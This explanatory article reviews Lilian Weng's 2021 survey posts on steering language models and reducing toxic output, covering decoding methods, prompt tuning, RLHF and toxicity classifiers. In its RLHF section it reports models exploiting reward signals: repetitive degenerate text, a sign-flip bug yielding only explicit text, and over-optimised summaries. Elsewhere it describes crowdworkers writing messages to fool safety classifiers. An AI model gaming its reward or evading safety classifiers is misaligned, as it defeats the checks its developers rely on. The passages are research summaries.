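# Lilian Weng's 2021 posts on steering and detoxifying language models

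## What are the two posts, and why were they written in early 2021?

*Controllable Neural Text Generation* and *Reducing Toxicity in Language Models* are two long survey articles on influencing what language models write. Lilian Weng, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published them on her personal blog, Lil'Log, on 2 January and 21 March 2021. A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text and writes by choosing one piece after another. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is built on such a model. The January post surveys methods for controlling the topic, style or sentiment of a model's writing. The March post surveys methods for detecting toxicity, which covers rude, abusive, hateful or threatening language, and for making models produce less of it.

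The posts are consecutive entries on the blog, and in the March post Weng refers readers to the January one for details of the steering methods. The blog's front page, *Welcome to Lil'Log*, lists reading times of 42 minutes for the January post and 23 minutes for the March post. Their reference lists contain 36 and 15 works, respectively, and the March post ends with an appendix on six public datasets of English text.

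The current version of the January post differs from the one Weng published on 2 January. On 1 February she replaced it with a "version 2.0", which added several papers and fixed typos. She probably added Prefix-Tuning, a method from a January 2021 paper, in that version. On 26 May she added P-tuning and Prompt Tuning, two methods from papers published that spring, and on 19 September a section on unlikelihood training, which penalises a model during training for giving unwanted words a high probability. The current text is therefore a good guide to what Weng thought worth knowing by that autumn, but not to what she had read by New Year. After September 2021 she stopped updating the post and covered later work in new ones, including a March 2023 introduction to prompt engineering (the craft of wording a model's input) that refers readers back to it.

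Weng describes the contents of Lil'Log as "learning notes". In OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022), an interview on the company's website, she said she came to deep learning fairly late and still considered herself a "newbie". She said she started the blog in 2017 because she could no longer keep the papers she had read organized, and that the best way to learn something is to make sure you can teach it correctly. Girl Geek X's *Lilian Weng*, a speaker profile from her years in robotics, has the same explanation.

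In both posts, Weng explains the methods in other people's papers, using the equations and figures, and reports their published results. She ran no new experiments for the posts and does not speak for OpenAI in them. She occasionally adds an opinion. CTRL, a model trained on labelled text, used the same label for everything from one source. Weng finds this "quite constrained" and expects that further training an ordinary model on a small labelled dataset would also work, though she leaves open how much data that would take. She also wonders what would happen if the toxicity classifiers in one experiment were trained on both of its datasets at once, and says she did not find the answer in the paper. Some figure references still read "Fig. X" instead of giving a number. The posts appeared on a personal blog without peer review, so anyone who needs an exact number has to check the cited papers.

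Weng wrote for OpenAI separately from her personal blog. She and a colleague turned her September 2021 post on training very large models into a shorter article for OpenAI's blog. Her front page has a note about that article, but no similar note for either of the posts on steering and toxicity.

Lil'Log was informal but respected among researchers. *Lilian Weng*, a page from ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, lists her as an invited speaker at "Beyond Static Papers", a 2021 workshop on new ways of sharing scientific understanding. There was also room for a survey. A month before Weng's January post, Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020) had observed in *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* that the field had a large body of work but no unifying theme.

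### How a language model writes

All the methods in the two posts are meant to get around a limit in how language models work.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

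$$p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j/T)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number set by the person running the model. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token story takes 500 rounds.

Suppose the text so far is "The wolf looked at the girl and", and the only possible next tokens are "smiled" with a score of 2, "ran" with 1 and "bit" with 0. The temperature changes their odds as follows.

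| Temperature | "smiled" | "ran" | "bit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. Decoding is the procedure that picks each token, and Weng opens the January post with its standard forms. Greedy search always takes the most likely token, which tends to make even a well-trained model repeat itself. Beam search keeps several of the best partial texts at every step and extends them all. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens, so *k* = 2 would rule out "bit" in the example. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. At temperature 1, a threshold of 0.9 would also rule out "bit", but 0.95 would allow it.

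None of these settings depends on what the words mean. They made "bit" rarer only because it was already unlikely. If the sentence had come in a horror story, "bit" might have had the highest score, and a lower temperature would then have made it more common.

The scores themselves come from training. Developers take a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

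$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

At each position $t$, the model receives a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the actual next token falls. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. This scheme is attractive because it needs no labelled data, and, as Weng notes, the web holds vastly more free text than any labelled dataset.

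However, the formula has no term for topic, tone or decency. A token from a forum thread full of slurs counts as much as a token from an encyclopedia, and the model lowers its penalty by predicting both well. The trained model assigns a probability to any text, given the text before it. But a user usually wants probable text that also has a certain attribute, such as a particular topic, a cheerful mood or freedom from insults.

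Weng gives the example of someone using a language model to write children's stories that are safe, educational and easy to understand. These are properties of the whole story, but the model picks one token at a time, using probabilities it learned from text as varied as picture books and horror forums. With plain sampling from a pretrained model, the user can control the content only by writing a suitable opening and hoping that the model continues in a similar way.

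Both posts also use two other tools. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on chosen examples or with rewards for good outputs, so that its weights change. A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to some category, such as toxic text. Weng sorted the known steering methods into three families: changing how the program picks tokens, designing the prompt, and fine-tuning. She wrote near the top of the January post that steerability was "still an open research question".

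### GPT-3 and the OpenAI API

Researchers had worked on steering for years, but in 2020 the models gained new users. In May, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, far larger than its predecessor GPT-2. In June, it began to offer the model commercially through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send in a text and get back a continuation. Access was by invitation at first, but the customers were building products for the public.

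Weng's blog followed these events closely. Lil'Log's list of posts on language has one entry from 2017, on word embeddings, and one from January 2019, on the pretrained models of the day. The next, on systems that answer factual questions, dates from 29 October 2020. Two weeks later, Weng added an example to it that she had made with the "OpenAI API (beta)". On 30 December she added GPT-3 to the 2019 post, and three days later she published the survey of steering methods.

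The version of GPT-3 that customers used through the API in 2020 continued text rather than acting as an assistant. Given the start of an insulting message, it would probably finish the insult, because similar messages in its training data continued that way. It could also produce offensive text after a harmless opening. OpenAI had not yet trained its commercial models to decline requests, as chat assistants now do. Customers could reword the prompt, adjust settings such as the temperature, and filter the output, but only OpenAI could access the weights and change the model itself.

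The opening of the March post seems to describe this situation. Large models, Weng writes, "unavoidably acquire certain toxic behavior and biases from the Internet", and using them safely in practical applications takes "a strong safety control over the model generation process". She takes the model's toxicity and biases as given and applies the control to the generation process. She also admits that she is still struggling to find a concrete definition of toxic content, on which researchers disagreed. The approach had changed by October 2023, when Weng wrote in the introduction to a post on attacks against language models that she and her team had put a lot of effort into building "default safe behavior" into the model itself, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model towards outputs that people prefer.

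### Weng's work at OpenAI

Weng came to the subject from robotics. According to The Org's *Lilian Weng*, a career profile, she had worked at Dropbox and the lending company Affirm before she joined OpenAI in February 2018. She told OpenAI's interviewer that she spent her first two and a half years there on the robotics team, which taught a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The team trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

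In the same interview she dated her next role, leading the Applied AI Research team, to "the beginning of 2021". iFeng's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that she helped set up the team and led it in 2021, as OpenAI's focus moved to its GPT models. These dates are too imprecise to show whether the January post came out of the new job, since she could have started before or after 2 January, a Saturday. But a survey of that length takes weeks, so she must have done most of the reading and writing in 2020. Her two and a half years on robotics, counted from February 2018, ended around August 2020, several months before she took the new title. She may well have started working on language models in those months, which would fit the blog's turn to language in October.

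Weng was clearly in the new job when she wrote the March post, and its subject matches her work there. When asked in 2022 which projects she was proudest of, she named three from Applied AI that concerned language-model safety. Her team had built evaluation data to measure how readily pretrained models produce hateful, sexual or violent text. It had also drawn up a detailed taxonomy of unwanted content and trained a classifier to detect it, the kind of work behind the moderation service that OpenAI released in 2022. In the third project, the team was working on techniques to make unsafe outputs less likely. The March post covers much the same problems in much the same order, from categories and data to detection and then detoxification, meaning any method that makes a model produce toxic text less often.

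Weng was probably reading up for work and publishing her notes, but this is an inference from the posts' timing and subject. In the interview she describes the blog as a way to stay curious and keep up with the field, and does not tie either post to a project. One of her remarks does connect their subjects. She said the most urgent challenges in AI were alignment (getting a system to do what people want) and safety, and that "to some extent" both might be a matter of controllability or steerability.

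Her later jobs at OpenAI stayed close to that concern. In *Prompt Engineering* (March 2023), the programmer Simon Willison still described her as leading applied research. After the release of GPT-4 that month, she built up the company's Safety Systems team, which had more than 80 people when she left, according to iFeng. By October 2024, when Rafieyan profiled her for Business Insider in *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, she held the title given in the headline. She resigned the following month, as Transformer reported in *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. At the end of July 2026, she returned to OpenAI to work on using AI models to build better ones, according to Constantin (2026) in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in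 days*. She had published a long survey of that subject on Lil'Log earlier that month.

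## How did the first post say a language model could be steered?

Weng's three families of methods differ in the work they require. Changing how the program picks tokens leaves the model's weights alone but usually takes extra computation for every token. Designing the prompt also leaves the weights alone, and the work is in finding the right input. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which takes a lot of computation at first but little or no extra computation for each text afterwards.

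### Changing how the program picks tokens

Guided decoding goes further than temperature or nucleus sampling, by changing the probabilities during writing to favour a wanted property. Weng's first example is a poetry program from the University of Southern California, which Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017) presented in *Hafez*. It uses beam search, and ranks each candidate word $w$ for a partial poem $b$ by this score:

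$$\text{score}(w, b) = \text{score}(b) + \log p(w) + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(w)$$

The first two terms are ordinary beam search. Each $f_i$ is a feature of the word, such as its length or whether it appears on a list of wanted words, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that the user sets. Suppose the model gives "light" a probability of 10% and "gloom" 2%. Their logarithms are −2.3 and −3.9, so "light" scores higher. If the user wants a sad poem and puts a weight of 2 on a list of sad words, the score for "gloom" rises to −1.9, above the score for "light". Adding 2 to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the probability by about 7.4. Several later methods in the post also multiply the model's probabilities by a bonus, and differ mainly in where the bonus comes from.

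According to *A Rose is a Rose is an Algorithm*, a USC Viterbi news article, 71% of users gave a higher rating to at least one poem they had adjusted. That standard is fairly easy to meet, since a user who tried several settings had several chances to like one. Weng writes that guided decoding "essentially runs a more expensive beam search".

A word list also ignores context, so "gloom" gets its bonus even in "not a trace of gloom". A classifier that reads the whole text would do better, but the program would have to run it on every possible next token, and GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. PPLM and GeDi are two methods that avoid this.

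Both methods fit better with guided decoding, because they act while the model generates text and leave its weights fixed. The simplest version of PPLM trains nothing. Weng files both under fine-tuning, in a part about "steerable" layers, presumably because they usually involve training a small extra model.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM. It changes the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes from earlier tokens and keeps in memory. For each new token, PPLM does the following:

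1. It runs the language model forward as usual, and an attribute model estimates how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute.
2. It works backwards to find which small changes to the hidden states would raise that estimate, and shifts them in that direction. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. It runs the language model forward again with the shifted hidden states and draws the token from the new probabilities.

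The shift in the second step is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $H$ is the hidden states, $a$ is the attribute, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients. The attribute model can be a classifier with about a thousand weights, or just a list of words on a topic. With a word list, PPLM raises the total probability of the listed words, and related words that are not on the list become more common too. This is an advantage over simply adding a bonus to the listed words.

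Changing the hidden states too much makes the model produce nonsense that still scores well on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the unmodified model's probabilities, and mix the old and new probabilities before sampling each token. They also generate several texts and keep the one with the best attribute score.

Human raters judged that unmodified GPT-2 stayed on the wanted topic in 11.1% of texts. Picking the best of several ordinary texts raised this only to 15.8%, while shifting the hidden states raised it to 46.9%, and doing both raised it to 51.7%. For sentiment, unmodified GPT-2 succeeded in 19.3% of texts. Picking the best text raised this to 41.5%, about the same as the 39.6% from shifting the hidden states, and the writing was more fluent (3.65 out of 5 against 2.79). Doing both reached 73.7%. So PPLM's shift was most useful when the model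 rarely produced the wanted text by itself. If a model often writes cheerful sentences anyway, sampling a few and picking the best can work well.

Weng calls the computing cost PPLM's "obvious drawback". GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoids most of it by using a small language model as the classifier. The small model has learned to write under two opposite labels, such as "positive" and "negative". At each step the program runs it once under each label and applies Bayes' rule:

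$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x \mid \bar{c})}$$

Here $x$ is the text including the candidate token, $c$ is the wanted label and $\bar{c}$ is the opposite one. Suppose the text so far fits both labels equally well, and the small model gives "smiled" a probability of 18% under "positive" and 2% under "negative". The chance that the text is positive if "smiled" comes next is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 90%. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust for the length of the text. A language model gives every token a probability in a single run, so two runs, one for each label, are enough to classify the whole vocabulary.

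The program then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by this chance raised to a power $\omega$, which sets the strength of the steering. In the invented example below, the wanted class is text suitable for children and $\omega$ is 2.

| Next word | Large model's probability | Chance of wanted class | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snarled" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
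| "smiled" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.57 |
| "waved" | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.181 | 0.42 |

The probability of "snarled", which was the most likely word, falls to almost zero. "Smiled" is still more likely than "waved", although "waved" is slightly more suitable, because the large model's probabilities still count. Taking logarithms turns this calculation into the Hafez score with one learned feature, which is another reason to class GeDi as a decoding method.

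Krause and colleagues measured generation speed on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The model took 0.060 seconds per token alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. At those rates, a 256-token text takes 15 seconds without steering, 24 seconds with GeDi and over 13 minutes with PPLM. Weng repeats the paper's claim that GeDi is 30 times faster than PPLM.

Comparing two labels also cancels out whatever they have in common. In one experiment, the small model had been trained on film reviews and then continued the openings of book chapters under the "positive" label. Raters thought 61% of its continuations resembled film reviews. Only 2% did when it guided the larger GPT-2 instead, and the text was slightly more positive than PPLM's (3.65 against 3.53 on a five-point scale).

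GeDi needs only the large model's probabilities for the next token, whereas PPLM needs its hidden states. That mattered to OpenAI's API customers, who could not access GPT-3's hidden states. Krause's team released code that included a way to guide GPT-3 through the API.

### Designing the prompt

Most of the prompt methods in the post are automatic. AutoPrompt (2020) uses gradients to search for a few trigger words that improve a model's answers when added to the input.

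A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, and a prompt made of vectors that match no real word can steer it too. Prefix-Tuning, introduced by Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang, puts a series of trainable vectors before the input at every layer of the model. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights frozen. Prompt Tuning, from Brian Lester and colleagues, is simpler and adds trainable vectors only to the input.

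Weng considers these methods to need far fewer resources than fine-tuning. She reports that AutoPrompt and Prefix-Tuning outperformed fine-tuning when there were only a few hundred training examples, and that Prompt Tuning became competitive with it once models had billions of weights. However, the vectors are sensitive to their starting values. Prefix-Tuning did badly when they started at random values and better when they started as the model's activations for real words, even irrelevant ones.

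*Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) points out that a trained prefix is fixed, so each new setting needs another one. Training a prefix also requires access to the model's gradients, so outsiders using GPT-3 couldn't do it.

Weng expected more research on automatic prompt design. But the results she gives for these three methods measure how well a model classifies text, recalls facts, summarises or turns tables into sentences, not the mood or safety of free writing. This family of methods had the least direct evidence for the problem at the start of her post, a storyteller suitable for children.

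### Fine-tuning

The most direct way to get a certain kind of text is to label it during training. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a control code before each training text to indicate its source or subject, and trained the model to predict the next token as usual. A user could then type a code to get the matching kind of text. Given the code "Horror" and the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene with screaming and a giant spider. With the code "Reviews", it began "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" and gave a rating of 4.0.

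This was reliable because the model had been trained to do exactly what the user later asked for, but it required a lot of computation. Keskar and colleagues trained a model with 1.63 billion weights from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, which took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised processors. The method was also rigid, because they had to choose the codes before training.

Weng also points out that CTRL offers no control over what *not* to write. A code makes the model write text like the training text labeled with that code, and no source on the web is labeled "anything but abuse". Keskar and McCann co-wrote the GeDi paper, which makes the same criticism and uses an opposite label to address it.

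The GeDi paper also partly tests Weng's guess that one could fine-tune an ordinary model with control codes on a small labelled dataset. The small model that wrote film reviews was GPT-2, fine-tuned in this way. It learned positive and negative tone, but it also picked up the subject matter of its training data. So she was right that the method could work, though a model fine-tuned on a small dataset from one source learns other features of that data along with the label.

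#### Learning from human preferences

Many aims have no labeled data. Researchers had long trained models with rewards from automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference text. Weng notes that these scores do not always match human judgments. She calls a reward learned from people's judgments a better way "to align what we measure with what we actually care about".

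Two OpenAI teams used RLHF in three stages. First, the language model wrote several outputs for the same input, and a person picked the best. The researchers then trained a reward model, which scores each output, to predict those choices. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people choose among four outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs, for which the reward model's training loss is

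$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the chosen output one point higher, it has in effect predicted the person's choice with 73% confidence, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that output one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so people never have to put a number on quality, which Ziegler and colleagues had found hard to get them to do consistently.

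Weng warns that people may disagree a lot when there is no clear right answer. For the sentiment task, two labellers chose the same one of four texts only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Her account of the sampling is slightly inaccurate. She says two of the four candidates come from the original model and two from the model in training, but the paper describes using that mix to check progress. The basic procedure draws all four from the original model.

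In the last stage, the reward has a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose an output has a reward of 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\pi$ is 20 times more likely than $\rho$ to write that output. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.7. If $\pi$ were a million times more likely to write it, the net reward would be about 0.6.

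The penalty keeps the text varied and close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out, their model wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". One night, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The text stayed fluent, but the model was now rewarded for writing what the labellers disliked. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished.

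With the signs correct, a model trained with 5,000 human choices wrote positive continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences, which labellers liked, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check. Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers and used larger models. Raters preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

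They also found that too much optimisation made summaries worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less. The method also took a lot of computing and labour. The reinforcement learning for their model with 6.7 billion weights took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), and the labelling took thousands of hours.

In early 2021, a reader of Weng's survey could reasonably have preferred PPLM, the cheaper method, to Ziegler's. Dathathri's team had compared PPLM with Ziegler's positive-sentiment model, and raters found the wanted sentiment in 84.4% of PPLM's texts and 13.3% of the other's. However, the PPLM team ran the test itself and used openings such as "The potato", which were unlike the book excerpts in Ziegler's training.

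#### Controlling a whole collection of texts

All these methods judge one text at a time. Some aims concern the whole output, for example that half of a model's biographies should be about women. No single biography can meet or break that rule. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat it as a condition on the model's probabilities, and look for the model that meets the condition while staying as close as possible to the original. The solution has the form

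$$P(x) = a(x)\,e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ is the original probability of a text, $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The values of $P$ need rescaling to add up to one. Their GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, each biography of a woman needs a bonus factor of about 12.5, which makes $\lambda$ about 2.5.

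The ideal result of RLHF has the same form, with $e^{r/\beta}$ as the bonus. RLHF researchers choose $\beta$ and accept the resulting mixture of texts, whereas Khalifa and colleagues start with the mixture they want and calculate the bonus from it. They also tried Ziegler's training method, using a classifier for "very positive" text as the reward. Even with the drift penalty, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples, one of them thanking readers for supporting journalism. Their own method produced much more varied text, though somewhat fewer samples met the condition.

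The formula gives the relative probability of finished texts but cannot be used to generate them token by token, so a second stage trains a language model to imitate it. The imitation is imperfect. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to 35.6%, or 36.7% in the paper's results table. Weng calls this "great progress", although it closed only about two-thirds of the gap to the target. When the researchers also asked for every biography to be about a scientist, 74.7% were, and 28.8% were about women.

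## How did the second post propose to detect and reduce toxic text, and did it work?

Training a program to detect toxic text requires deciding what counts as toxic. Weng has no concrete definition, so she quotes three. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Another definition covers anything that can offend or harm its recipients, and the last treats "toxic" as an umbrella term for offensive, abusive or hateful language. Weng doesn't choose among them, because the methods in the post work with any definition that can be written into the instructions for the people who label the data.

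That is true of the methods, but their results depend heavily on those instructions. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. They point out that Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on readers, but its labelling instructions accepted either. The effect on readers is also uncertain. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there.

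### Labelling data and training classifiers

Weng's main example of a labelling scheme comes from Marcos Zampieri and colleagues, who published 14,100 labelled English tweets in 2019. Labellers decided whether each tweet was offensive, whether an offensive tweet had a target, and whether that target was an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation. Swearing at a broken printer is offensive but has no target. Calling a colleague an idiot targets an individual. Insulting the followers of a religion targets a group, and researchers often call this kind of insult hate speech. The scheme separates kinds of offence well, but labellers still have to judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive.

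Most datasets come from crowdworkers, who can label a lot of text but need more checking than experts. Weng recommends including test items that experts have already labelled, writing detailed guidelines, taking the majority vote of several people, and recruiting labellers from varied backgrounds. A majority vote discards how much the labellers agreed, so a comment that three out of five people call toxic gets the same label as one that all five call toxic.

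Some researchers add machine-labelled text to a small labelled dataset. One group trained four kinds of classifier on Zampieri's tweets, ran them on unlabelled tweets, and kept over 9 million that the classifiers together labelled with high confidence. The new labels can repeat the classifiers' mistakes, and adding more of this data does not always help. When Jing Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research added machine-labelled text to a safety classifier's training data in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), its average score on four test sets fell from 81.6 to 79.9 out of 100.

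Classifiers trained on ordinary comments also tend to miss abuse that contains no swear words. Emily Dinan and colleagues (2019) addressed this with a method called "build it, break it, fix it". Crowdworkers write offensive messages that the current classifier wrongly labels safe. The researchers add these messages to the training data, retrain the classifier, and ask the workers to fool the new version. The messages collected this way had less profanity and more negation than ordinary offensive messages. After three rounds the classifier was harder to fool, but it did worse on ordinary messages than a classifier trained on them.

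This result made Weng wonder about training on both kinds of message, and the chatbot paper she covers later in the post includes results for that. Dinan's classifier scored 88.0 on ordinary messages and 41.8 on adversarial ones when trained only on ordinary data. Adding adversarial messages to the training data changed those scores to 83.7 and 67.6. A newer classifier trained on the same mixture scored 90.7 and 80.4, so developers could improve performance on adversarial messages without losing any on ordinary ones. Altered spelling can also mislead classifiers, and training against it requires some idea of which alterations to expect.

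### What a Perspective score means

Most detoxification studies of the time measured toxicity with Perspective API, Jigsaw's free scoring service. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and gives separate scores for attributes such as threats and insults. Weng explains that a higher score means the text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more severe. If "you idiot" scores 0.9 and a veiled threat scores 0.5, the insult is more likely to count as toxic, but it isn't necessarily worse.

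Even reading the scores as probabilities requires care. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, read them this way because Jigsaw calibrated them. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. There, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the text is toxic. If only 5% of texts are toxic, then by Bayes' rule the same score gives odds of (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95), or a chance of about 11%.

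The service also had a known bias. Weng quotes a warning from Gehman's paper that toxicity detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and in text written in African-American English. They rely too much on individual words, and words for minorities occur often in abusive comments. Toxicity can also be underestimated. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

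### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman's team built the standard test of whether a language model produces toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective toxicity scale, then split each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each one.

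The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Both measure a model's worst output rather than its typical output. A model that wrote toxic text 2.5% of the time, whatever the prompt, would have a toxicity probability of 47%.

That happens to be the figure for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways to lower it:

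| Method | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 87% | 47% |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 81% | 42% |
| Control code | 0.73 | 0.48 | 84% | 43% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 58% | 22% |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 49% | 17% |

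Banning swear words barely helped, because a model can write abuse without them. The Facebook team found the same with its chatbot, where the share of replies that a classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list of banned words and 7.9% with another. Labelling some training documents "toxic" or "non-toxic" and then asking the model for non-toxic text, as in CTRL, did little better. Further training on about 150,000 documents chosen for low toxicity worked much better.

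PPLM, which shifts the model's hidden states as it writes, has the best figures, but they probably overstate its performance. Because PPLM is so slow, the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for it, which gave it fewer chances to produce a bad one. With 10 attempts, the model in the example above would score 22% instead of 47%. PPLM's small lead over further training is therefore weak evidence that it was better. No method was reliable, either. For 327 prompts, every model tested produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9.

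### Using the model's own knowledge

All the methods in the table except the word filter need labelled examples of toxic text. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), Schick, Udupa and Schütze asked whether a language model could work without such examples, since its training data already contains plenty of abuse. For self-diagnosis, they gave the model a text, asked whether it contained, say, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The largest version of GPT-2 matched Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time, on a test where guessing would give 50%, and the smallest did no better than guessing.

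Self-debiasing uses the same knowledge during writing. The program runs the model on the text so far, $x$, and again on a version that begins by announcing that the text contains something unwanted, such as rude or disrespectful language. It then compares the two probabilities of each possible next word $w$:

$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{announcement}, x)$$

If the announcement makes a word more likely, $\Delta$ is negative and the program lowers the word's probability:

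$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta(w))\, p(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.20 normally and 0.26 after the announcement. Then $\Delta$ is −0.06, and with $\lambda = 50$ the multiplier is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The word's probability falls to about 0.01. Words that the announcement does not make more likely keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

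The formula uses the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio, so it penalizes rare words less. If the announcement raises a slur's probability tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the formula at the same strength multiplies the slur's original probability by 0.64.

Schick and colleagues tested the method on 1,225 prompts from Gehman's dataset that reliably provoke toxic text. GPT-2's continuations were toxic 61.1% of the time without the method, 34.7% at strength 50 and 29.5% at strength 100. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 17.5 to 19.2 and 21.4. (A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

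Weng has three objections. The evaluation relied solely on Perspective, which does not measure gender bias, for example. The method sometimes suppresses harmless words. And a model cannot correct a bias it does not detect. Schick and colleagues had already listed the first two as limitations, and a later version of their paper partly addresses the first by adding a human evaluation, which found no loss of fluency, and a test of how often models prefer stereotyped sentences, where 50% is ideal. Self-debiasing lowered RoBERTa's score on this test from 65.5% to 58.8%, but all three models tested got slightly worse on sentences about sexual orientation.

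### Rewriting text and layering defences

Weng also covers style transfer, which rewrites an offensive sentence as a civil one. Few datasets pair offensive sentences with civil versions, so researchers train a model to rewrite a sentence in the other style and then back again. They penalise it for failing to recover the original, which encourages it to keep the meaning. Style transfer suits comments that contain a point better than pure insults.

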